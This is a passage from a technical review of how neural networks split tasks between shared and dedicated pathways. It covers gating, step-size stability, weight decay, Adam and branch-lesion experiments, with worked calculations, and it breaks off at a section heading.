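| Starting weight in every layer | Shared pathway's part of each task | Dedicated pathway's part |
|---|---|---|
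| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |

Simulations of the routing task show the same dependence on starting weights. Networks with small and large starting weights both learned the trained tasks, but only those with small starting weights generalised to untrained ones. Large starting weights put the network in the lazy regime, so each input domain largely kept its own random code, and an output matrix trained to decode one domain did not work for another.

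Shared structure dominates reliably only when training covers enough of the possible tasks. With ten input domains and ten output domains, the threshold was about 40 per cent. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with real images. They rotated or scrambled the pictures differently for each input domain and shuffled the class labels differently for each output domain, which gave between 1,600 and 10,000 tasks. Accuracy on untrained tasks became nearly perfect once training covered about 40 per cent of tasks in linear networks and about 25 per cent in networks with a leaky ReLU nonlinearity, so the threshold varies with the type of network. These networks had only one hidden layer between all the inputs and all the outputs. Units within that layer could have specialised, but the networks had no separate dedicated pathways, so the experiment did not compare a shared pathway with dedicated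 ones.

### What the race requires

In the routing task, every input-output combination uses the same underlying mapping. The bias towards sharing depends on this strong assumption. If task A needs an output of 1 and task B needs −1 for the same input, their learning signals cancel in a pathway that is open for both. The shared pathway then learns nothing, and only the dedicated pathways learn the tasks. Real tasks usually fall between perfect agreement and perfect conflict, and the advantage of sharing should depend on how much they have in common.

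The race model also assumes that the gates are set in advance. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) describes a network that learns its gates and develops modules that specialise by task.

### When a pathway has to be kept apart

Sharing isn't always desirable. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studied data in which part of the problem follows a simple rule and part requires memorising individual cases. Each item has a few binary features, such as large or small and red or blue, and a unique identity label. Some outputs depend on the features, and others name the item.

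With three features there are eight possible items. A linear network needs all eight to learn the identity outputs, but three independent examples are enough for the outputs that follow the features. Three examples chosen at random are independent 57 per cent of the time, and four include three independent ones 91 per cent of the time. A module that learned only the relationship between features would therefore generalise after seeing half the data. Jarvis and colleagues call such a mapping systematic, and say that a module specialises when it learns this part of the problem in isolation. In their work on unequal layers, they used "specialise" to describe a single neuron that carries a whole feature.

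They compared three architectures:

| Architecture | What the feature outputs depend on |
|---|---|
| One dense network | Features and identity labels |
| Two modules with separate outputs but the same inputs | Features and identity labels |
| Two modules with separate inputs and outputs | Features only |

The dense network fails because every item appears with both its features and its identity label, so the two are correlated. One of the data's modes includes both kinds of input and both kinds of output, and a network that learns this mode can't learn one relationship without the other. Giving each kind of output its own module stops the identity outputs from affecting the features' module, but that module still receives the identity labels as inputs and uses them. Only a complete split solves the problem, and if the outputs are split imperfectly, the network behaves like the dense one.

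Jarvis and colleagues describe systematic learning as impossible in a dense network because their strict definition counts any dependence on the identity labels as failure, but this dependence can be small. With three features and one identity label of unit size per item, 8/9 of each feature output in a fully trained dense network comes from the correct feature and 1/9 from the labels. If the network trains on four items whose features are uncorrelated, its output for a new item has the correct sign and 80 per cent of the correct size. (These are original calculations from their equations.) The correct sign would be enough to get every new item right if the network only had to choose between two answers.

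The contamination was more serious in their nonlinear test. They placed three handwritten digits side by side and trained a convolutional network to name each digit separately with one set of 30 output units and the whole number with another set of 1,000. In a dense network, the error on the separate digits could not fall to its final level until the error on the whole number had fallen too, and the network generalised poorly. When they split the convolutional layers into two halves, one for each set of outputs, the network named the separate digits with almost no error on new images. The pattern held on average over ten runs. Both halves received the whole image, so the experiment shows the benefit of separate outputs but doesn't test the claim that the inputs need separating too.

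The complete split is task specialisation, but the researchers built it in. It shows what dedicated pathways can be good for but gives no reason to expect gradient descent to create them.

### Why ReLU units respond to several contexts

Each unit in a ReLU network behaves like a linear unit whose gate closes when its weighted input is negative, so the network sets its own gates. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) used this to look for the gated linear network that best imitates a given ReLU network.

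They began with a version of "exclusive or" in which a third input also separates the two classes, by an adjustable margin of 2Δ. A gated network can solve this with two pathways that use the third input or four that ignore it. The ReLU network's loss closely followed that of whichever gated network learned faster, which switched at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value, the ReLU network adopted the more complicated four-pathway solution, even though a straight boundary would have separated the classes. This is good evidence that learning speed, rather than simplicity, determines the choice of gates, at least on small problems.

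In the main task, the network received an item and a context and had to produce some properties that applied in every context and others that applied in only one. With three contexts, the ReLU network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that was always open and three more that were each open in *two* contexts. With four and five contexts, each additional pathway was open in all contexts but one. No hidden unit served only one context, so the network didn't use an obvious solution, which is to have one pathway that is always open plus a dedicated pathway for each context.

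This looks like a strange way to solve the problem, because each pathway produces outputs that are wrong in some of the contexts where it is open. The other pathways cancel these errors. The table shows one way of producing a property that an item has only in context 1. (The numbers are an original illustration. They assume that the always-open pathway supplies the average.)

| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
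|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Closed in context 1 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Closed in context 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Closed in context 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

Sharing a pathway speeds up learning because a pathway that is open in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as one dedicated to a single context. When Jarvis and colleagues simulated a gated network with a dedicated pathway for each context, it learned more slowly than the ReLU network and its loss followed a different course.

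They also present a proof that the arrangement is unique for this task, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. They first show that units in a single hidden layer can only gate by context or respond to a single example, then that responding to single examples is slower. This leaves pathways for one context and pathways for two, and they used simulations to decide between those. The result is convincing for the data they used, but it isn't a general theorem about ReLU networks.

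With a second hidden layer, units could gate by combinations of item and context, but the network still used one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two contexts. Its first layer was active for every input and worked as a linear layer. The loss now followed a different course in each of 100 runs because the weights took varying amounts of time to line up with the modes. As a result, a gated network imitated the network less closely.

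This pattern can mislead researchers who use lesions to look for task specialisation. Silencing the pathway that is closed in context 2 damages performance in contexts 1 and 3 but not in context 2. A researcher who tested only contexts 1 and 2 would see damage only in context 1, and could easily conclude that the pathway was dedicated to that context.

An experiment with two contexts seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained a network with one ReLU layer to report a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. With small starting weights, the hidden layer represented the relevant position in each context and largely suppressed the irrelevant one, whereas with large starting weights it represented both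 positions in both contexts. Saxe and colleagues cite the small-weight result as an example of the solution with one pathway per context.

The two findings may be consistent. With only two contexts, a pathway that is open in all but one is open in exactly one, so the pattern from *Make Haste Slowly* would give dedicated pathways for two contexts and shared ones for three or more. The two-context case is an extrapolation, since the paper's experiments used three to five contexts. The blob tasks also had little in common for a shared pathway to learn.

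Computations for different tasks can be separable even when individual units respond to several tasks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to damage either of two unrelated tasks without damaging the other. In networks with tanh units, the separation score was 0.00 when they silenced individual units and 0.47 when they silenced patterns of activity across many units. They had searched for patterns that would separate the tasks, but they tested them on new data. Such a pattern is spread over the whole network, so it is not a pathway in the architectural sense.

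### How far sharing conflicts with concentration

The race predicts how many tasks the winning pathway will serve when pathways have different gates, while the theory of identical pathways predicts how copies with the same gates divide a single mode. Both predictions can hold in a network with just one pathway that is open for every task, because the mode can concentrate in that pathway while the tasks share it.

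A dedicated pathway's head start can offset the advantage of sharing. In the two-layer example above, where the shared pathway's contribution starts at 0.0001, each dedicated pathway would have to start about 70 times stronger to carry half of its task. (This is another original calculation.) Random differences between wide pathways are ordinarily much smaller than that. When two tasks need exactly the same mode and all the weights start small, the shared pathway should therefore carry most of both tasks for almost any random starting weights.

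If the network has several copies of the shared pathway, every copy serves the same number of tasks, so counting routes no longer predicts how the copies divide the mode. The division depends on their depth and starting weights. Overlapping tasks would end up in one shared pathway if the copies are deep and one has a large enough lead, and in several if the copies are shallow.

The ReLU results are harder to reconcile with concentration. Each context depends on several pathways, so the tasks are divided among pathways as well as sharing them. This is partly because the pathways can't replace one another. A pathway that is open in contexts 1 and 2 sends the same signal for an item in both, apart from a contribution from the context input that is the same for every item, and other pathways are needed to distinguish the contexts fully. Since no single pathway can perform such a task, depth can't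 concentrate it in one.

The networks were also shallow. Those with one hidden layer have two-layer pathways, which would keep the ratio of their starting strengths even if they were identical and started with balanced layers. The experiment with a second hidden layer found the same kind of gating, but it didn't measure how units with the same gate divided a mode among themselves. Concentration could still occur within each group while the task as a whole remained spread over several groups.

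## Theory: how step size and weight penalties change the division

The conservation law for identical pathways holds only for infinitely small steps. With a finite step size η, plain gradient descent cannot settle at a solution with sharpness above 2/η, so it can no longer reach some of the splits that small steps lead to. Kim and Lee calculated which splits become unreachable, and in pathways with more than two layers these are the most concentrated ones.

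### Why a concentrated mode is sharper

Take a mode of strength s and H pathways with L layers each. As before, a pathway with layer weights a contributes σ = a^L, and a small nudge to one of those weights changes the output by a^(L−1), or σ^(1−1/L), times the nudge. At a solution with no error, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of these factors over all the layers of all the pathways:

sharpness = L (σ₁^(2−2/L) + … + σ_H^(2−2/L)).

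With two layers the exponent is 1, so the sharpness is 2s however the pathways divide the mode. With more than two layers the exponent is above 1, and the sum is smallest when all the terms are equal, just as 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². Dividing the mode equally among H pathways multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L−1) relative to putting it all in one pathway.

For example, a single 20-layer pathway that carries a mode of strength 1 has a sharpness of 20, so it is unstable at any step size above 0.1. Two such pathways with equal shares have a sharpness of about 10.7 and remain stable up to a step size of about 0.187. Between these values, the formula gives the most lopsided split at which training can settle. (The splits are original calculations.)

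| Step size | Most lopsided stable split |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 100/0 |
| 0.12 | 90/10 |
| 0.15 | 77/23 |
| 0.18 | 60/40 |
| 0.187 | 50/50 |

The effect is weaker in shallow networks. With two pathways of three layers, equal division lowers the sharpness by only 21 per cent. Step sizes between 0.67 and 0.84 rule out full concentration but permit equal division. Even at great depth, two pathways can't lower the sharpness by more than half.

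### Concentration first, then oscillation

In Kim and Lee's simulations of two 20-layer pathways, training went through two phases when the step size η was above 0.1. At first the weights were small and the curvature was low, so the stronger pathway pulled ahead, just as it does with small steps. As its contribution approached 1, the sharpness rose past 2/η. The output then swung above and below the target while strength moved from the stronger pathway to the weaker one, until the sharpness had fallen to about 2/η.

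A small example shows why the swings transfer strength. Each step changes a layer weight by η × (the error) × a^(L−1). Suppose two four-layer pathways have layer weights of 0.9 and 0.7, and the output is too high, with η times the error equal to 0.1. The weights fall to 0.827 and 0.666. If the output is then too low by the same amount, they rise again, but only to 0.884 and 0.695. Neither returns to its old value, because the upward step starts from a smaller weight and smaller weights move less. The stronger pathway's layer weight has lost 1.8 per cent and the weaker one's only 0.7 per cent. Training soon makes up the loss in total output, and the weaker pathway ends up with a larger share than before. (The numbers are an original illustration.)

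A large step size limits concentration but does not necessarily equalise the pathways, because the transfer stops once the split is stable. Under small steps, 20-layer pathways that start from 0.011 and 0.010 end with an 87/13 split. At a step size of 0.12, splits up to 90/10 are stable, so that result should not change. A step size of 0.15 should reduce the imbalance to about 77/23.

The proof covers less than the simulations do. Kim and Lee prove that oscillation reduces the imbalance only near equal division, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that training always gets there after the first phase. They also assume that at every step the sharpness differs from 2/η by no more than a multiple of the squared error. This can't be right for small swings. The weights grow and shrink as the output swings, so the sharpness changes by an amount proportional to the error itself, which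 is much larger than its square. The conclusion survives under a weaker assumption. If successive errors have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, expanding two steps of the update shows that the gap between the pathways' values of σ^(2/L−1), which small steps keep constant, shrinks with each pair of steps. (This correction is also an original calculation.)

### The upper limit on step size

Even equal division is unstable if the step size exceeds a limit, which is about 0.187 in the 20-layer example with two pathways. A second limit comes from the first phase, when one pathway carries nearly the whole mode and its curvature is highest. A very large step can then flip the sign of the pathway's weights, which stops the rebalancing.

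Take a single five-layer pathway with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.87. If its layer weights reach 0.91, the next step takes them to about 1.13, and the one after that to −0.13. With a step size of 0.8, the worst overshoot still comes back to a positive value. (These figures are original calculations from the update rule.)

Kim and Lee derive the largest step size at which a pathway recovers from every possible overshoot. This limit equals a constant γ divided by the sharpness of the single-pathway solution. The constant is 3.66 for three layers, 4.22 for five and 5.84 for 20, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the depth. The limit for 20 layers and a mode of strength 1 is therefore about 0.29.

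With two or three pathways of that depth, the stability of equal division sets the tighter limit. With four, equal division would be stable up to 0.35, so training can't reach it by this route without exceeding the guaranteed range. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and a larger step may still work in a particular run.

Kim and Lee suggest that this helps explain learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting with small steps and increasing them later. Small early steps would protect the dominant pathway while it is most fragile, and larger ones would then spread the mode out. They report no experiment with warm-up, so this is a conjecture.

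### Strong modes divide first

All the modes in a network train with the same step size, but strong modes have higher curvature. A mode carried by one pathway becomes unstable when the step size η exceeds 2/(L s^(2−2/L)), so the strongest mode is the first to spread across pathways, and weaker modes may stay in one.

The range of usable step sizes is narrow enough to make this a serious restriction. With two 20-layer pathways, a step size that destabilises a mode with less than 72 per cent of the strongest mode's strength would also prevent the strongest mode from settling at all. In Shi and colleagues' eight-item tree, the second mode has about two thirds of the strength of the first. With two seven-layer pathways the cut-off is 75 per cent, so only the first mode could be forced to divide. (The cut-offs are original calculations.)

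This is almost the reverse of the small-step result, in which strong modes concentrate the most. It also means that a task may be only partly concentrated. If two tasks share a strong mode and each has weaker modes of its own, large steps could spread the shared mode over all the pathways while leaving the weaker modes concentrated.

### Pathways of unequal depth

When pathways differ in depth, the shallower one has a large advantage under small steps, because small weights produce a stronger learning signal in a shallow pathway than in a deep one. Kim and Lee extended the sharpness formula by giving each pathway its own depth L, and found that the flattest solution is no longer an equal split. They then trained pairs of pathways with depths of 3, 5 and 7 layers, using the largest step size at which the flattest split is stable. Each pair converged to the split that the formula predicts.

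Large steps bring the deep pathway into use, but most of the mode stays in the shallow pathway, where small steps would have put it. Their description of this as overriding the shallow pathway's advantage is therefore too strong. For a mode of strength 1 and pathways of three and seven layers, solving their equations gives a flattest split of about 81/19 in favour of the shallow pathway. Its sharpness is 2.67, compared with 3 when the shallow pathway carries everything. (These are original calculations.)

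Their explanation also wrongly states that concentrating a mode in a shallow pathway gives a sharper solution than concentrating it in a deep one. By their formula, the sharpness of a lone pathway at strength 1 equals its depth, so the seven-layer pathway is sharper. For these depths, their statement is true only of modes weaker than about 0.11. The predicted splits don't depend on this statement, so the simulations still support the formula.

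Large steps also prevented the concentration that Kim and Lee had found in their three-layer tanh network. With the largest step size that the linear theory allows for equal division, the network's two pathways ended up with nearly equal shares of the strongest mode. Tanh networks typically needed slightly larger steps than linear ones to balance fully. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the test was small and used full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Training on small random batches adds noise that the analysis leaves out.

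### Weight decay pulls the other way

Weight decay is a standard addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squares of all the weights. People usually add it to prevent overfitting, but in deep pathways it also limits the number of active pathways.

A pathway that contributes σ does so most cheaply when all its layers have equal weights, σ^(1/L). The sum of their squares is then L σ^(2/L), and the total for the network is

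L (σ₁^(2/L) + … + σ_H^(2/L)).

The table compares this cost with the sharpness for a mode of strength 1.

| Layers | Sharpness: one pathway | Sharpness: two equal pathways | Squared weights: one pathway | Squared weights: two equal pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.38 | 3 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.7 | 20 | 37.3 |

In a two-layer network, the weight penalty and the sharpness are the same however a task is split among the subnetworks. In a deeper network with L layers, splitting the task equally among H subnetworks, rather than leaving it to one, multiplies the weight penalty by H^(1−2/L) and divides the sharpness by the same factor. Weight decay therefore favours leaving the whole task to one subnetwork, but large steps rule out that solution because it is sharper.

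The learning equations show how the penalty removes the weaker pathway. If e is the remaining error and β is the strength of the weight decay, each layer weight changes at the rate

a (a^(L−2) e − β).

Suppose the stronger pathway's bracket is zero, so its weights have stopped changing. With more than two layers, the weaker pathway has a smaller value of a^(L−2), so its bracket is negative and it shrinks. The stronger pathway grows to compensate, the error falls a little, and the weaker pathway keeps shrinking until it is gone. With two layers, a^(L−2) is 1 for both pathways, so their ratio never changes. With one layer, both pathways end up with the same weight.

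By the same equation, weight decay can keep a deep pathway with very small starting weights from learning anything. In a four-layer pathway with starting weights of 0.1 and a target of 1, a² e is at most 0.01, so any weight decay stronger than that drives the weights to zero. Weaker decay lets the pathway learn but eliminates a rival more slowly, so training may end before concentration is complete.

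Kim and Lee's loss contains no weight decay, so their experiments don't show how the effects of weight decay and step size combine. Weight decay would probably increase the imbalance until training settles near the most lopsided split that is stable at the given step size.

### Does weight decay separate tasks?

Weight decay concentrates each mode in one pathway, but it does not give different tasks different pathways. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) shows that the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a single deep linear network with L layers is L times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. Each mode therefore adds its own term to the penalty, and if the layers are wide enough, two independent modes have the same total penalty in one pathway as in two.

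When tasks overlap, weight decay discourages dedicated pathways. For example, suppose two tasks of strength 1 have separate outputs, and the angle between their input directions has a cosine of 0.5. With four-layer pathways, the weight penalty is 8 if each task has its own pathway and 7.79 if the pathways carry combined modes that each serve both tasks. If the tasks depend on the same input direction, the penalties are 8 and 4.76, respectively. (These are original calculations from the formula.) The reduction is small at moderate overlap, so weak weight decay may take a long time to produce it.

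### Penalties that make every split equally cheap

Other penalties don't have the same bias towards concentration. Wang and colleagues studied parallel networks in which each branch narrows to a single number before its output layer, so in the linear case it can carry at most one mode. Training a network with two or more layers is a non-convex problem, so an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. For two-layer networks with weight decay, there is an equivalent convex problem, where this can't happen. With more layers, the penalty on a branch depends on σ^(2/L), which is non-convex, and the usual derivation no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the squares in the penalty with L-th powers. For the simple pathways used here, the penalty on L layers of weight a is then L a^L, which equals L σ. The total penalty for a mode of strength 1 is therefore L, whether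 one pathway carries it or ten share it.

With this change, Wang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if there are enough branches. Every minimisation problem has a dual, a related maximisation problem whose maximum can't exceed the original minimum. The duality gap is the difference between these two values. When it is zero, solving the dual, which is convex, gives the exact minimum of the original problem. At most KN + 1 branches are needed for K outputs and N training examples, so ten outputs and 1,000 examples need at most 10,001. The result holds for both linear and ReLU branches.

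In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) analyse another penalty for parallel ReLU networks. For each subnetwork, they multiply the weights along every path from input to output, square the products, add them up and take the square root. The penalty is the sum of these values over all subnetworks. For three-layer networks, they prove that training with this penalty is equivalent to a convex problem with group sparsity, where each group corresponds to a subnetwork. The solution therefore tends to set all the weights in some subnetworks to exactly zero.

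The penalty doesn't favor one identical pathway over another, although it seems to encourage concentration. A pathway with one weight per layer has only one route, so its penalty is σ, and the total is the same whether two pathways split a mode as 1 + 0 or 0.5 + 0.5. The penalty can remove a subnetwork that computes something unnecessary, but it doesn't favor removing one that carries half of a useful mode.

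All these results describe the lowest point of the penalised loss, which training may not reach. Ergen and Pilanci tested this on a toy problem with five examples, training each network from five random starts with stochastic gradient descent. With five subnetworks, the final loss was between about 4 and 34 times the true minimum. With 40, it was within about 30 per cent of the minimum every time. The extra subnetworks made a good solution easier to find, which is a reason to include them even if the final network doesn't need them all. The comparison measured only the loss, so it doesn't show how many subnetworks remained active.

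### When one unit serves several outputs

Each hidden ReLU unit is a two-layer pathway, so weight decay doesn't affect how these units divide a single mode, but it does affect whether they serve one task or several. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) explains the latter effect.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves its contribution unchanged. Among these rescalings, the weight decay penalty is smallest when the two sets of weights have equal length, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. Shenouda and colleagues use this to show that weight decay is equivalent to fixing the length of each unit's incoming weights at 1 and penalizing the length of its outgoing weights. Statisticians call this kind of penalty a multi-task lasso, which treats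 each unit's weights to all the outputs as one group.

Suppose two tasks both need the same feature with strength 1. The possible arrangements cost the following (the costs are original calculations):

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| One unit serves both tasks | √2, or 1.41 |
| Two identical units each carry half of both tasks | 1.41 |
| Each task has its own unit | 2 |

Weight decay therefore rules out the dedicated arrangement but penalises the other two equally. In networks with one hidden layer, it favours sharing but not concentration.

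Shenouda and colleagues call this effect neuron sharing, and say it encourages solutions in which every unit contributes to every output. Sharing helps only if the tasks can use the same features. If a feature helps one task and is irrelevant to the other, connecting it to both adds an error that other units have to cancel. Shenouda and colleagues also prove that some optimal solution needs no more hidden units than the square of the number of training examples, however many outputs there are. But this bound is loose, and it doesn't imply that gradient descent will leave the extra units inactive.

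### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Most of the theory so far assumes plain gradient descent, but many large networks are trained with Adam. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients move further than they otherwise would. When Adam uses only the current gradient, it becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

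*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares stochastic gradient descent, sign descent and Adam in a model with 1,000 weights and two tasks, each corresponding to a separate direction in weight space. One task was more frequent than the other. With stochastic gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rarer task grew in proportion to the imbalance. With sign descent, it levelled off at about twice the time needed for the common task. Adam fell in between. Under sign descent, the common task initially determines the direction in which almost every weight moves. Once the network has learned that task, the rarer one determines these directions, and the network learns it at full speed.

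Sign descent would also change the competition between pathways, although the model does not include them. If every layer weight grows at the same speed, the difference between two pathways' layer weights stays constant, and depth no longer amplifies an initial lead. Two 20-layer pathways whose layer weights start at 0.011 and 0.010 would end with a split of about 52/48, compared with 87/13 under gradient flow.

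The race between shared and dedicated pathways would change even more. A shared pathway normally wins because it receives learning signals from several tasks, but sign descent ignores the size of the signal. In the earlier two-task example with starting weights of 0.01, the shared pathway would carry half of each task instead of 99 per cent. (These are original calculations for one weight per layer.)

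The sign descent equations show the likely direction of the effect, but they aren't predictions for Adam. Adam averages past gradients, which makes its updates less extreme than those of sign descent. It also rescales each entry of a weight matrix separately. In a real matrix, each entry usually affects several modes, so the modes no longer learn independently. The equations were solvable because they assumed this independence.

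Adam also changes the stability limit. Because each weight has its own effective step size, a single threshold of 2/η no longer applies to the ordinary curvature of the loss, and Kim and Lee's ranking of the splits may not hold. The results about weight decay depend less on the optimiser because they concern the penalised loss itself. Using Adam doesn't change the best solutions of that loss, but the proofs don't establish which solution Adam reaches.

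## Experiments with networks built from separate branches

The equations so far describe linear pathways trained by plain gradient descent. To find out whether nonlinear networks divide tasks in a similar way, researchers have built networks with separate branches, trained them on two or more tasks, and silenced the branches one at a time. *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop paper, reports an especially direct test because its main experiments did not penalise using both branches.

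### Two tasks and two different branches

The images were 32-by-32-pixel Gabor patches, which are sets of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. The researchers gave the stripes a random angle and size, and added a random number to every pixel to change the image's average colour. They trained on 20,000 images and tested on 10,000. In the first experiment, the network had to report two numbers, the angle and the average colour.

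Both branches received the whole image, and a final linear layer added a weighted sum of one branch's outputs to a weighted sum of the other's. Each branch, together with its part of that layer, is therefore a pathway. One branch was convolutional and scanned the image with small filters. The other was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer received every pixel. The researchers expected the convolutional branch to suit the angle task, which depends on local edges, and the fully connected branch to suit the average-colour task.

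The table gives the mean squared error on the angle task with different branches silenced after training, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Active branches | Angle error |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.0074 |
| Convolutional only | 0.0074 |
| Fully connected only | 0.3367 |
| Neither | 0.3367 |

The fully connected branch made no measurable contribution to the angle task, and the other branch made none to the colour task. This allocation was the same in all ten runs and is task specialisation in the strict sense. Testing each branch alone also rules out a hidden backup, which a single lesion might have missed.

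The error of 0.3367 is close to one third, which is what a network would score by always guessing the middle of a range from −1 to 1. If the researchers scaled the angles that way, the intact network's typical error was about 8 degrees. (This is an inference from the numbers.)

Depth alone can't explain the allocation. Counting the final layer, the fully connected branch has three weight layers and the convolutional branch has five. In the linear theory, small steps give a shallow branch a large advantage, so the fully connected branch should have learned both tasks. It learned only colour, so the convolutional branch's better fit to the angle task must have outweighed its greater depth. This is consistent with a race in which the faster learner removes the error first. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't train each branch alone to measure its speed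 on each task.

### Two identical branches

The researchers then used two convolutional branches with the same design and replaced the colour task with reporting stripe size. Over five seeds, the intact network had an average angle error of 0.0079. With only one branch active, the error was 0.0498 for one branch and 0.2724 for the other, compared with 0.3381 when both were silent. The researchers report that the two tasks consistently went to different branches, although both branches were occasionally involved in the angle task.

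The 0.0498 average has a standard deviation of 0.0832, which is larger than the average itself. These numbers are almost exactly what one would get if the same branch did the whole angle task in four runs and the other branch did most of it in the fifth. This too is an inference, but if it is right, the angle task switched branches relative to the size task in the fifth run, because the researchers had labelled the branches by their performance on the size task. The two tasks then can't have been cleanly separated in all five runs.

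The tasks were most likely separate in four runs and mostly shared a branch in one, but the text is unclear about which error belongs to which branch, and the opposite reading would put both tasks in one branch in most runs. If each task settled in a branch by an independent coin toss, at least four separations in five runs would occur 19 per cent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that each task tends to concentrate in one branch, but weak evidence that different tasks settle in different branches more often than chance would produce. About 18 runs would usually be enough to distinguish a true separation rate of 80 per cent from chance. (Both figures are original calculations.) In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used a different design and found that separate branches don't ensure separate functions.

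The researchers trained these networks with Adam. If Adam behaved like sign descent, the branches would have divided each task fairly evenly. The observed concentration therefore suggests that the sign-descent equations are a poor guide to Adam in these networks.

### Changing the importance of a task

One might expect a network to devote more of its capacity to a task that counts for more in the loss. The researchers tested this by training on

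α × (angle error) + (1 − α) × (error on the other task)

for values of α from 0 to 1. The allocation hardly changed, even when the loss depended almost entirely on one task.

The linear theory predicts this if the tasks use different modes. Multiplying a task's error by α slows the growth of its modes by the same factor in every pathway. The factor cancels when one compares the pathways, so the conservation law gives the same final split, although the network learns the less important task later. (This is an original deduction.)

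At α = 0 or 1, the network trains on a single task. With one convolutional and one fully connected branch, it left one unused. The researchers noticed that, when the branches were identical, networks trained on one task were more likely to use both branches than networks trained on two. They give no figures, but this result would be hard to reconcile with the linear theory, in which a mode concentrates to the same degree whether or not the network learns others. They suspect that the branches' functions push each other apart during training. Comparing one-task and two-task training over many seeds would test that idea.

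### Alternating between tasks

Because of this observation, the researchers tried training on one task at a time. They trained identical branches on angle for n epochs, then on size for n epochs, and so on for 500 epochs. To limit forgetting, they added elastic weight consolidation, a penalty that protects weights. They also used dropout, which silences a random half of the affected units at each training step. They had used neither method in the earlier experiments.

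The angle errors, averaged over five seeds, were:

| Active branches | Switching every epoch | Switching every ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0065 | 0.0835 |
| Better branch only | 0.0065 | 0.1247 |
| Worse branch only | 0.3392 | 0.2453 |
| Neither | 0.3392 | 0.3397 |

With one-epoch blocks, one branch performed the entire angle task. With ten-epoch blocks, both branches contributed to both tasks, although one branch was usually more important for each task. Increasing the blocks to 20 epochs did not spread the tasks further.

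Longer blocks also made the network's angle error with both branches active 13 times as high, or about 26 degrees instead of 7 on the scale assumed above. The experiment therefore compares concentration in a network that had learned the task well with division in one that had learned it poorly. The final measurement was also taken at the end of a block on one task, when the network may have partly forgotten the other.

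Elastic weight consolidation and dropout may have contributed to the effect of longer blocks, but they can't be the whole cause, because the one-epoch runs also used them and still concentrated the task. As in Jarvis and colleagues' two-neuron network, the elastic weight consolidation penalty may have protected both branches and left neither free for the second task, which could explain the high error. The researchers reported no long-block runs without this penalty, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

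### A network that learns its own gates

In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, longer blocks had the opposite effect and made pathways more specialised. The network has a weight matrix W and a single adjustable gate c for each pathway, so with two pathways its output is

c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x.

The researchers generated two random tasks that require unrelated responses to the same input, and trained the network on them in alternating blocks. The network received no input identifying the current task. Gradient descent adjusted both the weights and the gates, but the gates responded about 43 times as fast. A penalty discouraged negative gates and kept the sum of the gates close to 1. This penalty is zero whether the gates are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't force the pathways to specialise.

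In the early blocks, both matrices changed to fit the current task. After several switches, each matrix came to specialize in one task, and the network adapted to a new block mainly by opening one gate and closing the other. A comparison network with slow gates and no penalty kept overwriting both matrices. These results are averages over ten seeds.

The process starts from a small difference. Suppose both gates are at 0.5, and each pathway has learned a mixture of the two tasks:

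| | Strength for task A | Strength for task B |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pathway 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The combined output has a strength of 0.5 for each task. When a block of task A begins, the correct strengths are 1 and 0, so the errors are +0.5 and −0.5. A gate's learning signal is the sum of its pathway's strengths, each multiplied by the corresponding error. For pathway 1 it is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and for pathway 2 it is −0.1. So gate 1 opens and gate 2 closes.

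Each pathway's weights change in proportion to its gate. If the gates reach 0.7 and 0.3, pathway 1 does 70 per cent of the learning in this block and moves strongly towards task A. In the next block the roles are reversed, and pathway 2 moves strongly towards task B. After both blocks, the pathways differ more than before, which makes the gates separate faster the next time. (The numbers are an original illustration.)

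Fast gates also preserve what each pathway has learned. For two fully specialised pathways, the researchers derived the formula

w = √(1 − (r/2)(1 − c²)),

where w is the difference between the pathways' weights, c is the difference between their gates, and r is the gates' response time divided by that of the weights. Both differences start at 1. Halfway through a switch, when the gates are equal, w is 0.99 with the fast gates used here but 0.71 if gates and weights respond equally fast. (These values are original calculations from the formula.) The formula leaves out some learning that affects both pathways alike, which the researchers observed as well.

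### Why longer blocks had opposite effects

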